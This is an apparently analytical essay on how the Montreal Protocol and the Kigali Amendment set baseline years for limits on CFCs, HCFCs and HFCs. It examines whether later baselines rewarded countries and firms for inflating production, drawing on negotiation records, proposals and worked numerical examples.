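The reports of the three negotiating sessions do not record anyone recommending 1986 on the grounds that a later year would encourage factories to produce more. Some later histories say the parties chose the year to prevent cheating, but the session reports do not directly support this.

In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), the chief US negotiator for Article 2 recalled that Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, spent most of his time at Montreal in a back room arguing about the target year for reductions and the percentage that countries would have to cut by then. This suggests the dispute was about deadlines, though a private conversation about the base year may not have been recorded in the minutes.

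Convenience adequately explains the choice of 1986. Most governments wanted to begin with a freeze, and a freeze normally starts from the current level. In February 1987 the latest complete year was 1986, and the experts asked for that year's figures, or for those from 1985 if they were better. The European Community's concern about trade data also shows that governments were considering which data they could get.

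The dates in Article 2(6) are the best evidence that the negotiators also thought about strategic behaviour. If they had only wanted to spare countries the cost of abandoning half-built plants, the contract date would have been enough. They also set an earlier date by which national legislation had to provide for the plants, which excluded any that a country had approved during the talks. They may simply have copied the circumstances of the Soviet plants into the text, but the effect was the same.

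Producers had some chance to anticipate the 1986 baseline. UNEP's governing council had called in May 1985 for work on a protocol, with a draft to follow in 1987, so CFC producers knew throughout 1986 that limits might be coming. But a producer who raised output early in 1986 was betting that governments would agree on limits and choose that year as the baseline. Halon producers had even less reason to raise output. In December 1986 the delegates were still arguing about whether the talks could cover halons at all, and the July draft still had the halon freeze in square brackets.

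### Output and allowances before the freeze

The treaty placed no limit on CFC production from the end of 1986 until July 1989. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used, rose in 1987 and had begun to fall by 1989. In 1985 the world made about 340,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 440,000 of CFC-12 and 160,000 of CFC-113, which was used mainly as a solvent. Even if output had stayed at that level, the world would have made more than 2.3 million tonnes of the three chemicals in the two and a half years before the freeze.

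The increase in output in 1987 could not raise a 1986 baseline. Ordinary demand could explain the increase, and so could stockpiling, because a tonne made in June 1989 and sold in 1992 did not count against any limit. Before September 1987, a few firms may also have hoped for a later base year, but extra output in 1987 would not have raised a baseline under the 1990 option.

The United States still had to divide its national limit among firms, which could have started a new contest for market share even with the total fixed. In December 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting CFC production to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and freezing halons at 1986 levels, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In its final 1988 rule, the agency allocated allowances according to each firm's 1986 output.

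Suppose one firm made 60 tonnes in 1986 and another made 40, and the smaller firm expanded to 60 tonnes in 1987. Under the 1986 rule, the smaller firm would still receive 40 per cent of the allowances. With a 1987 baseline, each firm would have received half, giving the smaller one a quarter more allowances and its competitor fewer. By using the treaty's base year, the agency gave firms no reward for expanding after 1986. This also disadvantaged firms that had expanded because they had more customers, and any that had entered the market since.

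The CFC rule based allowances on a single year, so a producer whose plant had broken down in 1986 would have received a smaller share from then on. The agency's later HFC rule used each firm's three best years from 2011 to 2019, which reduced the effect of one bad year.

### The 1989 and 1991 baselines

When the parties added more chemicals in 1990 and 1992, they again gave industrialised countries past base years, 1989 or 1991. Producers of some of these chemicals had plenty of warning. In December 1986 the scientists advising the negotiators recommended that the treaty list candidates for later regulation, partly as a guide to industry. Two months later, they listed methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-22 (also called HCFC-22) among the greatest threats to ozone. By 1989 a producer of methyl chloroform could have guessed that limits were coming and, from the example of 1986,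 that they would be based on recent output. Methyl bromide was on neither that list nor the longer list of candidates that delegates discussed in February 1987.

The parties also extended the exception for unfinished plants to the chemicals they added in 1990. The amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* keeps the original dates and still adds a plant's output to the country's 1986 production. Read literally, this has no effect on the limits for the newer chemicals, because those limits are percentages of 1989 output. A plant that was already running in 1989 would have counted towards that baseline anyway.

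## Later baselines for developing countries before Kigali

The 1987 treaty based developing countries' CFC limits on their average consumption in 1995–1997, which was still in the future, or on 0.3 kilograms per head if that was lower. The freeze began in July 1999. The limit fell to 50 per cent of the baseline in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

From July 1999 to the end of 2009, the CFC limits added up to 6.95 times the baseline. Unless the per-person ceiling applied, one extra tonne of CFC-11 in 1996 therefore added about 2.3 tonnes to the later limits, compared with 5.5 for HFCs in Group 1. The CFC figure was smaller mainly because the limits reached zero after ten and a half years.

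### When the ceiling removes the gain

A hypothetical country of 50 million people has a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, or 15,000 tonnes. If its ordinary demand in the baseline years is 16,000 tonnes a year, its baseline is 15,000 tonnes. Importing another 4,000 tonnes a year would cost money without raising the baseline.

If ordinary demand is only 13,000 tonnes, the country can raise its baseline by importing more, but only to 15,000 tonnes. If it imports 18,000 tonnes a year, it buys 5,000 tonnes it doesn't need each year to raise its baseline by 2,000, because the last 3,000 don't raise it further.

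The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head is a good safeguard for any country near it, because a government can't easily inflate its population. Few countries were near it, because they had qualified for Article 5 status by consuming less than that amount.

China and India were both far below the ceiling. With about 1.2 billion people, China had a ceiling of roughly 360,000 tonnes, while its consumption in 1995–1997 averaged about 58,000 tonnes. India's average was about 6,700 tonnes, roughly a fortieth of its ceiling. The ceiling therefore did not weaken the incentive for the countries with the most room to expand.

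### The production baseline of 1997

The treaty at first based all of a developing country's CFC limits, including its production limit, on the consumption average. The 1997 adjustment, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, gave production its own baseline with the same years and ceiling.

This made a large difference to exporters. India made about 22,600 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–1997, more than three times what it consumed. The old rule, read literally, would have limited its production to about 6,700 tonnes a year from 1999, apart from any allowance for supplying other developing countries. China produced about 47,000 tonnes a year, less than it consumed, so the new rule gave it a lower production limit than the old one.

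The change also meant that an Indian factory could raise a baseline by making more CFCs for export, which had not raised any baseline under the old rule. But only three and a half months of the baseline period remained, so producing 20 per cent more until the end of December would have raised the three-year average by about 2 per cent. A firm that anticipated the change could have gained more by increasing production earlier, and India's exporters had an obvious reason to hope for the change.

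### The alleged bump in CFC figures

Campaigners later claimed that countries had inflated their CFC baselines. In September 2007 the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* described a "conspicuous 'bump'" in some countries' figures shortly before and during the baseline years. It illustrated this with a chart of one unnamed developing country.

The chart is weak evidence. The country consumed less than 2,500 tonnes a year, a small amount compared with China's consumption, and the campaigners chose it because it fitted their argument. Its consumption also began to rise before 1995, the year extra tonnes started to count toward the baseline. A later fall would be hard to interpret too, since the freeze was approaching and the treaty's fund was paying factories to switch to other chemicals.

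Trade may also have raised developing countries' output at that time. Industrialised countries had to end most CFC production by 1996, the middle year of the baseline, so customers elsewhere had to look for new suppliers. The three-year averages for China and India do not distinguish between these causes, because they do not show whether output jumped when the period began.

China, the largest producer of CFCs, had a generous baseline but stopped producing and consuming them by July 2007, except for a limited amount for medical inhalers. That was two and a half years before the deadline, according to the official report of that year's meeting of the parties, issued with UNEP's *Provisional agenda* (2007). By then, China no longer had a use for any extra tonnes in its baseline.

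### The 2015 baseline for HCFCs

The incentive was far larger under the first HCFC rule for developing countries. In 1995, the parties agreed to freeze these countries' consumption at its 2015 level from 2016 until 2040, when the limit would drop to zero. Each extra tonne consumed in 2015 would have allowed a country one more tonne in each of the next 24 years.

| Developing countries' baseline | Sum of later limits, as a multiple of the baseline | Later tonnes permitted by one extra baseline tonne |
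|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1995–1997 | 6.95 | 2.3 |
| Methyl bromide, 1995–1998 (1997 schedule) | 11 | 2.8 |
| HCFCs, 2015 (replaced) | 24 | 24 |
| HCFCs, 2009–2010 | 11.6 | 5.8 |

In September 2007 the parties replaced 2015 with the average of 2009 and 2010 and moved the freeze to 2013. Consumption and production then had to fall by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. From 2030 to 2040 countries may use an average of 2.5 per cent of the baseline a year to service old equipment. These changes cut the reward for an extra tonne from 24 later tonnes to 5.8, or from 13.8 to 3.7 with a discount rate of 5 per cent. (The figures leave out the part of the HCFC baseline that the Kigali Amendment later added to HFC baselines.)

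Moving the baseline from 2015 to 2009–2010 also excluded several years of ordinary growth. Using World Bank projections, the Environmental Investigation Agency expected developing countries' HCFC consumption to grow by 10.9 per cent a year and almost treble between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, the 2009–2010 average would be about 43 per cent below the 2015 level, even if nobody tried to inflate either figure.

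### The proposals of 2007

Six proposals were on the table before the September meeting. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *HCFC Phase-out* (2007) compared them in June.

| Proposed by | Baseline for developing countries' consumption | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | 2010 | 2012 |
| Iceland, Norway and Switzerland | 2014, or 152% of 2005 if lower | 2015 |
| Mauritania | 2015, or 2006 plus a percentage still to be agreed, if lower | 2016 |
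| Mauritius | 2010–2012 average | 2016 |
| Micronesia | The same as Mauritania | 2016 |
| United States | 2010 | 2011 |

Iceland, Norway and Switzerland combined a future baseline with a ceiling of 152 per cent of 2005 consumption. Consumption growing by 10.9 per cent a year would pass that ceiling in about four years and reach roughly 250 per cent of its 2005 level by 2014. A typical fast-growing country would therefore have reached the ceiling long before the baseline year and would have gained nothing by importing more. Slower-growing countries would still have had an incentive to import more, but only up to the ceiling.

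The parties did not adopt this ceiling. At the projected growth rate, the baseline they chose would have come to about 160 per cent of the 2005 level, close to what the three countries wanted. But it had no upper limit, so a country that grew faster, or reported that it had, would get a higher baseline.

At the September meeting, the United States suggested a baseline of 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The final deal gave developing countries the later baseline in exchange for deeper cuts.

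### Arguments for an earlier baseline

Supporters of the change argued mainly that it would protect both the ozone layer and the climate. The treaty's technical advisers, the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, had just published their *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007). They told the meeting that ending HCFC use 15 years sooner could avoid up to 18 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions by 2050. They also thought that preventing growth in HCFC use might cost less than replacing additional factories and equipment later.

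Funding helped the two sides reach agreement. Many developing-country delegates saw new HCFC commitments as a way to keep the treaty's fund going after the CFC phase-out, and China obtained assurances on funding and access to alternatives. Kuwait objected that a faster phase-out was unrealistic when Asian cities were growing quickly and alternatives were lacking.

In the published accounts of the meeting, no delegate warns that countries might expand until 2015 to get a higher limit. Someone may have raised this in the small group that settled the baseline in private. Several delegates warned in open session that carbon credits could encourage firms to make more HCFC-22, so they understood this kind of problem.

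In June the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, preferred a 2005 baseline, with a modest allowance for growth up to the freeze, because countries had already reported that year's figures. It did not yet mention the incentive to inflate baselines. By September it was recommending a 2007 baseline and a 2008 freeze, partly to prevent "baseline 'inflation'" in either real or reported output. It pointed out that firms might be able to make up to twice as much as they reported. China alone had an estimated capacity of 368,000 tonnes a year, so its firms could have increased output quickly without building new plants.

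A 2007 baseline would have been much harder to inflate than one based on 2009–2010, because more than eight months of 2007 had already passed. But the negotiators were unsure how accurate the HCFC data from before 2007 were, and the final decision called for surveys to improve them. Choosing future years gave governments time to count properly, although some still asked to revise their figures afterwards.

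### Carbon credits for HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC, also produce a little HFC-23 as waste. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2-equivalent under the rules of the time. The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, let approved factories in developing countries sell one carbon credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they avoided by burning this gas.

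Suppose a plant makes 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 3 tonnes of HFC-23. Burning the HFC-23 earns 35,100 credits, worth $351,000 at $10 each. The Environmental Investigation Agency found HCFCs on sale for as little as $1 a kilogram. At that price, the 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 would bring in $100,000, and the plant could make a profit even if it gave the HCFC-22 away.

Published estimates also suggested that the credits gave producers a strong incentive to make extra HCFC-22. Michael Wara calculated in a 2007 *Nature* article, quoted by the Environmental Investigation Agency, that producers could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling refrigerant. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the credits were worth up to ten times the cost of dealing with the HFC-23 and were likely to exceed the revenue from HCFC-22. These estimates do not measure how much extra HCFC-22 producers made.

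The crediting rules weakened the incentive to expand. Only plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 could qualify. Output above a plant's approved level earned no extra credits, so plants had a strong reason to keep producing up to that level but no direct reason to exceed it. The HCFC baseline had no such cut-off, so production above the approved level could still help raise a country's limit.

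Firms may have expected the rules to loosen. In May 2007, climate negotiators were discussing whether new plants should qualify, according to the UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 facilities* (2007). A firm that expected them to agree had a reason, unrelated to the HCFC baseline, to build capacity.

The technical panel reported that 260,000 tonnes of HCFC production qualified for credits in 2007, or 60 to 63 per cent of developing countries' output. The remaining 150,000 to 170,000 tonnes, roughly, earned none. Carbon Market Watch (2010) described world HCFC-22 production as about one third in industrialised countries, one third in credited plants in developing countries and one third in other plants in developing countries. If both estimates are roughly right, the credited share of developing countries' output fell from over 60 per cent to about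 half, so output must have grown faster at plants without credits than at plants with them. The credits alone can't easily explain that difference.

Carbon Market Watch also argued that extra HCFC-22 from credited plants would mostly displace output elsewhere, because other factories already supplied the market. This is plausible for refrigerant, which is such a small part of the price of an air conditioner that cheaper gas would probably add little demand. The technical panel expected cheaper gas to raise demand more in foams and aerosols. If the displacement argument is right, the credits affected which factories made the gas more than how much was made worldwide.

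### How much of the growth came from the baseline

HCFC production was already rising fast before the parties chose 2009–2010 as the baseline years. In the Environmental Investigation Agency's chart, China's production, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, climbs steeply up to 2005 but stays below 18,000 tonnes. The 2015 baseline can hardly explain that rise, since output in 2005 could not count towards it. The low HCFC prices that campaigners reported in 2007 were not a sign of baseline inflation either, because they came before the new baseline years began.

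China's baseline was its average production in 2009–2010, about 29,100 weighted tonnes. If production was 18,000 tonnes in 2005 and grew at the projected 10.9 per cent a year, it would have averaged about 28,700 tonnes in 2009–2010, leaving about 1 per cent of the baseline unexplained by projected growth. If production was 16,000 tonnes in 2005, the same growth would have given an average of 25,500 tonnes, leaving about 12 per cent unexplained.

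This calculation is rough because it applies a forecast of developing countries' consumption to one country's production, and the forecast already includes whatever effect the credits had by 2007. It also ignores the 2008 financial crisis, which probably slowed ordinary growth and so left more of the increase to be explained by the baseline. Still, the projected trend accounts for most of the increase, and the baseline probably for a small part at most.

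Figures for 2011 and 2012 are a better test, because those years came between the baseline period and the freeze, as 2023 did for Group 1's HFCs. A sharp drop in 2011 would suggest baseline inflation.

Production after 2013 is less informative because the treaty had begun to limit it. China could make 29,100 weighted tonnes in 2013 and 2014, and 10 per cent less from 2015. In 2013 the treaty's fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030 and retire its plants, including idle ones. China already had plenty of idle capacity in 2007, so the idle plants are not clear evidence that producers expanded to raise the baseline.

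Total HCFC-22 output is also a poor guide, because it includes feedstock for plastics such as Teflon, which does not count toward baselines. Making HCFC-22 for feedstock still produces HFC-23, and China kept paying factories to destroy that gas after the freeze. According to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024), the subsidy was 4 yuan per tonne of CO2-equivalent in 2014 and fell to 1 yuan in 2019. For a plant whose HFC-23 waste equals 3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output, that is about 1,400 yuan per tonne of HCFC-22 in 2014 and 350 in 2019. Feedstock producers could collect this money without affecting any baseline.

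## How the Kigali Amendment's baseline years were negotiated

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009. By 2016, 41 parties had made four formal proposals, which suggested baseline years for developing countries ranging from 2009–2012 to 2028–2030. If a country's HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year, the low end of the worldwide rate at the time, its average for 2028–2030 would be five times its average for 2011–2013.

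### The four proposals

The table draws on UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) and, for the North American schedule, EPA's *North American 2015 HFC Submission to the Montreal Protocol* (2015). It leaves out the share of older HCFC use that each proposal added to the HFC figures.

| Proposed by | HFC years for developing countries | HFC years for industrialised countries | Final limit for developing countries |
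|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Mexico and the United States | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 15% of baseline from 2046 |
| European Union | Consumption 2015–2016, production 2009–2012 | 2009–2012 | 15% from 2040 (production only) |
| Eight island states, including Micronesia and the Philippines | 2015–2017 | 2011–2013 | 10% from 2040 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2013–2015 | 15% from 2050 |

When the parties met in Kigali in October 2016, only the North American proposal would have based developing countries' baseline entirely on past years. The European proposal came close, because its production years had ended in 2012 and its consumption period had only two and a half months left. The island states' period had more than fourteen months left.

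India's proposal would have given firms more than eleven years' notice. The freeze would have started in January 2031, the day after the baseline period ended, and the parties would have set the cuts between then and 2050 five years at a time. If they had set no cuts before 2050, one extra tonne in a baseline year would have allowed 6.3 more tonnes by the end of 2049, compared with 5.5 tonnes by the end of 2044 under Group 1's final terms.

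### Six positions in July

Governments first debated the baseline years in detail in Vienna in July 2016. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP 3)* (2016) records suggested baseline periods for developing countries that started as early as 2016. Kuwait wanted to wait until industrialised countries had completed 70 to 80 per cent of their own phase-down, which would have been about 2029 to 2034 on the schedule the parties later agreed.

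UNEP's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* lists the six positions held at the end of the meeting. The last column adds what the developing countries in each row accepted in October.

| Supporters in July 2016 | Baseline years | Freeze | Outcome in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries, the EU, the US and other industrialised countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 2020–2022, freeze in 2024 |
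| China and Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | China: 2020–2022, freeze in 2024. Pakistan: 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba and the English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 2020–2022, freeze in 2024 |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 2024–2026 | 2028 | The same |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |

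The notes to the July table specify an average over three consecutive years, so the three years would have come from within the longer periods that China, Pakistan and Iran wanted. One option in Vienna was to let each country choose its own three years. A country with growing use would have chosen the last three, and a country that had seen all its figures could have picked the highest.

None of the six positions used past years. Three months before Kigali, the United States, Canada and Mexico had in effect dropped the only fully past baseline proposed for developing countries by moving from 2011–2013 to 2017–2019. Industrialised countries presented the change as a concession, on the grounds that their joint offer in Vienna would give developing countries higher baselines than the North American proposal, with some allowance for growth and for missing data.

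One supporter of a 2017–2019 baseline counted 121 parties in favor of it. But China and India, two large producers, wanted later years, and outvoting them would not have solved the problem because the amendment would bind only countries that ratified it.

### The two-group compromise

On the Tuesday of the Kigali meeting, Kuwait, speaking for the developing countries, proposed two baselines, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. China explained that developing countries' positions varied widely and that each could choose the period that suited it. Canada objected that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which years each country would choose, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016). The climate benefit depended on whether the later period was chosen by a few countries with low HFC consumption or by several with high consumption.

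Ministers and negotiators settled the package in private meetings on Friday, and the parties adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m. on Saturday, 15 October. The African, island and like-minded Latin American countries accepted a later baseline than they wanted so that there would be only two groups. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia still preferred a freeze in 2025 and had their position recorded in the meeting's report, but did not block the agreement.

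The Gulf states got the years they had asked for in July. Pakistan did better, with a freeze at least two years later than the one it had supported alongside China.

India moved its baseline four years earlier, from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026, and its freeze three years earlier. With use growing at 10 per cent a year, the earlier baseline would make its HFC part about 32 per cent lower. India also dropped its proposal to exclude HFC-23, the waste gas from HCFC-22 factories, from the treaty's controls.

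At the same time, and perhaps in return, India obtained several things it wanted. The share of its HCFC baseline that counts towards its HFC baseline is 65 per cent, double the 32.5 per cent it had proposed. Its freeze comes four years after China's, and its limit stays at 70 per cent of the baseline until the end of 2046, when China's will already be at 20 per cent. The parties also left hydrofluoroolefins, the newer refrigerants, off the list of controlled gases, as India had asked.

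Other gains applied to every developing country. The treaty's fund would cover patents, royalties and some research needed to replace HFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) records that Anil Madhav Dave, India's environment minister, had named intellectual property among seven unresolved issues that week. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* does not link any of these terms to India's move on the baseline years, so it is unclear which of them persuaded India.

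Money was probably part of the pressure too. During the talks, the Centre for Science and Environment, a campaign group in New Delhi, complained that industrialised countries were using early finance and an exemption for hot climates to isolate the countries that supported a 2024–2026 baseline. Its account is partisan, but in Vienna industrialised countries had openly linked early funding to early limits.

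### How much notice each group had

| Countries | Time from adoption to the first baseline year | Baseline years | Full years between the baseline and the first limit | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | None: the years were over | 2011–2013 | 5 | 90% in 2019 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | None: the years were over | 2011–2013 | 6 | 95% in 2020 |
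| Group 1 | 3 years 2 months | 2020–2022 | 1 | 100% in 2024 |
| Group 2 | 7 years 2 months | 2024–2026 | 1 | 100% in 2028 |

China had asked for at least two years between the baseline and the freeze. For both groups, the freeze starts two years after the last baseline year, but only one full calendar year falls in between. Governments have that year to report their data and set up quotas.

The 2017–2019 option would have begun less than three months after adoption. Factories with idle capacity could still have raised output, but a company would have struggled to plan, finance and build a new plant in time to affect more than the last year or so. Moving the period to 2020–2022 added three more years of ordinary growth to the baseline and gave producers longer to prepare. Group 2's producers had more than twice as long as Group 1's.

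Group 1's freeze began on 1 January 2024, the same day Group 2's baseline period began. Any Group 1 factory that supplied extra HFCs to the Gulf or India during that period was already working under a national production limit.

### Special terms for Russia and four other countries

Industrialised countries had less trouble agreeing on their own baseline years. The EU had collected HFC trade data since 2006, and Australia had good data from 2004. China said in Vienna that most of the proposed industrialised baselines would come to roughly the same amount.

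Russia and Belarus were the main exceptions. In July they asked for a 2009–2013 baseline and a freeze in 2020 instead of a cut in 2019, and Belarus said it had no system for recording HFC imports and exports. In October the two countries, with Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, accepted the same 2011–2013 years as everyone else. In exchange they could add 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline instead of 15, and they got a slower start:

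- 2020 to 2024: 95 per cent of the baseline, where other industrialised countries were at 90 per cent until 2023 and 60 per cent in 2024
- 2025 to 2028: 65 per cent, against 60 per cent for the others
- 2029 onwards: the same percentages as the others

From 2020 to 2028 the five countries' limits add up to 7.35 times the baseline, compared with 6.6 times for other industrialised countries, a difference of about 11 per cent. That difference does not include the five countries' larger HCFC share. These concessions are real, but they gave nobody a reason to make more HFCs because the baseline years had already passed. The negotiators could have helped developing countries in the same way, by setting their limits at higher percentages of a past baseline.

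### The case for later years

The simplest argument was that many developing countries used very few HFCs. In Vienna the EU acknowledged that an early baseline for these countries would be based on little or no HFC use, plus a share of their HCFCs. Dave said in Kigali that India accounted for about 2 per cent of world HFC emissions, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Most of the air conditioners and refrigerators that would use HFCs had yet to be sold. Pakistan, China and India insisted that the limits should not hold back their growth.

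This is a strong argument for a generous limit but a weaker one for future baseline years, because the parties could have allowed for growth in other ways. Canada suggested starting from the total emissions the parties wanted and working back to the baselines. Micronesia similarly argued that what matters is how much refrigerant a country may use.

Suppose a country used an average of 100 tonnes a year in 2011–2013 and its use grew by 10 per cent a year. It would average about 236 tonnes in 2020–2022. A limit of 236 per cent of the past baseline would have allowed the same amount without rewarding extra production. However, negotiators would have needed a growth forecast for each of more than 140 countries, and every government would have had a reason to argue for a high one. A percentage limit would also give no allowance to a country whose baseline was zero. Future baseline years avoid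 the need for forecasts by using actual figures, but countries can easily inflate those figures by producing more in the baseline years.

In Kigali, Afghanistan asked for a baseline year of 2017 and a freeze in 2024. Firms would have had seven years to adapt, and their production after 2017 would not have raised the limit. This would have been harsh for a fast-growing country. If its use grew by 10 per cent a year, returning to the 2017 level in 2024 would mean cutting use almost in half, unless the HCFC component of the baseline raised the limit enough to offset the growth.

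Another common argument was that data were missing. Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia all said they lacked reliable figures, and some had no system for counting HFCs. The treaty's technical panel could not give country-level figures either. But the treaty's fund was already helping well over a hundred countries to survey their use, and Senegal expected many of the results by 2017. Armenia recalled that most countries had no accounting system when the CFC baselines were set, and that phase-out had still succeeded. The lack of data was a good reason not to use 2011–2013 in many countries, but it does little to justify waiting until 2024 and does not justify waiting until 2028.

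Saudi Arabia wanted a later date to avoid "double conversions". A factory that had to stop using HCFCs might switch to an HFC because it was the only practical choice, and then have to replace its equipment again a few years later. A later freeze would give the factory longer to use that equipment. Developing countries still had most of their HCFC phase-out ahead of them in 2016, with large cuts due in 2020 and 2025, so HFC use was likely to rise even in a country with no economic growth. Several governments replied that firms in many sectors could already skip HFCs, and that the fund was paying them to do so.

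### The case against later years

Mexico argued most persistently for early baseline years. It said that a late baseline would delay both the limits and the funding to meet them, and that developing countries would fall behind as others moved to newer technology. Switzerland added that if developing countries' limits lagged too far behind, their producers would lose customers in industrialised countries or have to convert without the fund's help.

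Negotiators also had to consider the damage to the climate. At the start of the Kigali meeting, the treaty's technical panel presented estimates of what each proposal would achieve in developing countries by 2050 and what it would cost the fund.

| Proposal | Emissions avoided, billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Cost to the fund, billion US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
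| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's proposal was estimated to deliver about a third of the benefit of the North American proposal at almost three times the cost. Late limits cost more because industry keeps installing equipment that uses HFCs, which must later be converted or kept supplied with gas. The EU argued that a long transition would leave a long "servicing tail" of old machines.

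However, the estimates do not show how much of this comes from the baseline years. The European proposal used earlier years than the island states' proposal, but its estimated benefit was 21.6 billion tonnes smaller. This is mainly because the panel assumed no cuts before the final step in the European and Indian proposals, since neither specified any. The EU objected that it intended to agree on cuts by 2020, and another delegate said much the same of India's plan. The panel's figures therefore probably understate the benefits of both proposals.

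### Who warned about a reward for expansion

The panel's estimates also left out baseline inflation. Answering questions about the report on the Monday of the Kigali meeting, co-chair Bella Maranion noted, according to UNEP, that the panel had not considered the effect of "countries increasing their production of HFCs in order to raise their baselines". The panel had estimated demand from the equipment that people were likely to own, so its figures could not include HFCs that firms made only to raise a baseline.

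The minutes do not include the questioner's name. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports the answer more vaguely, stating only that the panel had not looked at the impact of late baselines for developing countries. Still, the exchange shows that the problem came up in open session five days before the parties adopted future baseline years for every developing country.

Other parties raised related concerns. In Vienna, Burkina Faso and Mexico said India's proposal would allow exponential growth in HFCs, by which they may have meant ordinary growth, deliberate expansion or both. China and Saudi Arabia feared a spike in HFC imports or production in industrialised countries if those countries had no freeze, or none until 2019. Such a spike could only have been stockpiling or ordinary sales, because it would have come too late to affect a 2011–2013 baseline. The concern applied more strongly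 to developing countries, where a spike during the baseline years would also raise the limit.

### Whether the second group's later years mattered

On 12 October, with the two-group plan under attack, the Indian campaigners published Centre for Science and Environment's *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016). They used the technical panel's data to compare three cases:

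- All developing countries use 2020–2022: 64 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent avoided
- All use 2024–2026: 51 billion tonnes
- China uses 2020–2022 and all the others use 2024–2026: 59 billion tonnes

The mixed case reduces the benefit by only 8 per cent, which the group called insignificant. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that China accounts for 60 per cent of developing countries' consumption. If moving every developing country to the later years reduces the benefit by 13 billion tonnes, moving only those that account for the other 40 per cent of consumption reduces it by about 5 billion.

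This was too pessimistic about the size of Group 2. Only ten countries joined it, while Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and many others joined China in Group 1. If the ten had 20 per cent of consumption, the same method gives a loss of 2.6 billion tonnes, or 4 per cent. The final schedules allow both groups more HFCs than the campaigners assumed, but this reduces the total benefit more than it changes the gap between the groups.

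Assuming fixed shares, by contrast, could understate the emissions from Group 2's later limits. India and the Gulf had reason to expect fast growth in air conditioning, which could raise Group 2's share over time. Whether the total is "insignificant" is a matter of judgement. The group pointed out that 5 billion tonnes spread over 35 years is about 140 million a year, but the total is roughly equal to the United States' carbon dioxide emissions in a single year.

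The choice of group made a large difference to how much HFC a country could use. Ignoring the HCFC component, a country whose HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year until a limit stopped it could use about 70 per cent more HFCs from 2024 to 2050 in Group 2 than in Group 1. It would have four extra years without a limit, then a baseline 46 per cent higher, and then slower cuts. The HCFC component narrows this gap because it is the same in both groups.

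The campaigners were probably right that Group 2's later baseline years would do the climate fairly little harm, provided that firms did not inflate their output. Their calculation cannot be used to check that condition, because it relies on the same demand estimates that left out baseline inflation. It also compares one future baseline with another, not with a baseline of past years. If China had 60 per cent of the consumption, the most important decision was to give China a baseline of 2020–2022 instead of years that were already over.

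## Why some HFC baselines exceed actual use

Every HFC baseline includes an HCFC component based on years that had already passed when the Kigali Amendment was adopted in 2016. This component equals 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline for developing countries and 15 per cent for most industrialised ones. In many countries, this fixed addition raised the limit well above actual HFC use.

### Why the amendment counts HCFCs

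HCFCs and HFCs have many of the same uses. In 2016, negotiators expected HFCs to replace a lot of the HCFCs that developing countries still had to phase out, so a limit based on HFC use alone would have been too low.

The figure of 65 per cent matches the HCFC schedule, which allowed developing countries to consume that share of their HCFC baseline from 2020 to 2024. Negotiators assumed that countries would use all of it, according to Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement*. Let H be a country's average HFC use in 2020–2022 and C its HCFC baseline, both in CO2-equivalent. Let u be the share of C that it still consumed in 2020–2022. Then:

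total use of both gases = H + u × C

HFC baseline = H + 0.65 × C

difference = (0.65 − u) × C

If u is 0.65, the HFC baseline equals the country's total use of HFCs and HCFCs, so the country could replace its remaining HCFCs with HFCs of the same warming effect without exceeding the limit. If u is lower, the baseline is higher than that total.

The Green Cooling Initiative argues that countries which quickly cut HCFCs get "a severely overestimated" baseline. Some of them switched to HFCs, so the formula counts the same demand twice, once in the HFC average and again in the HCFC component. Others switched directly to gases such as propane, so their baselines allow for HFCs they don't need.

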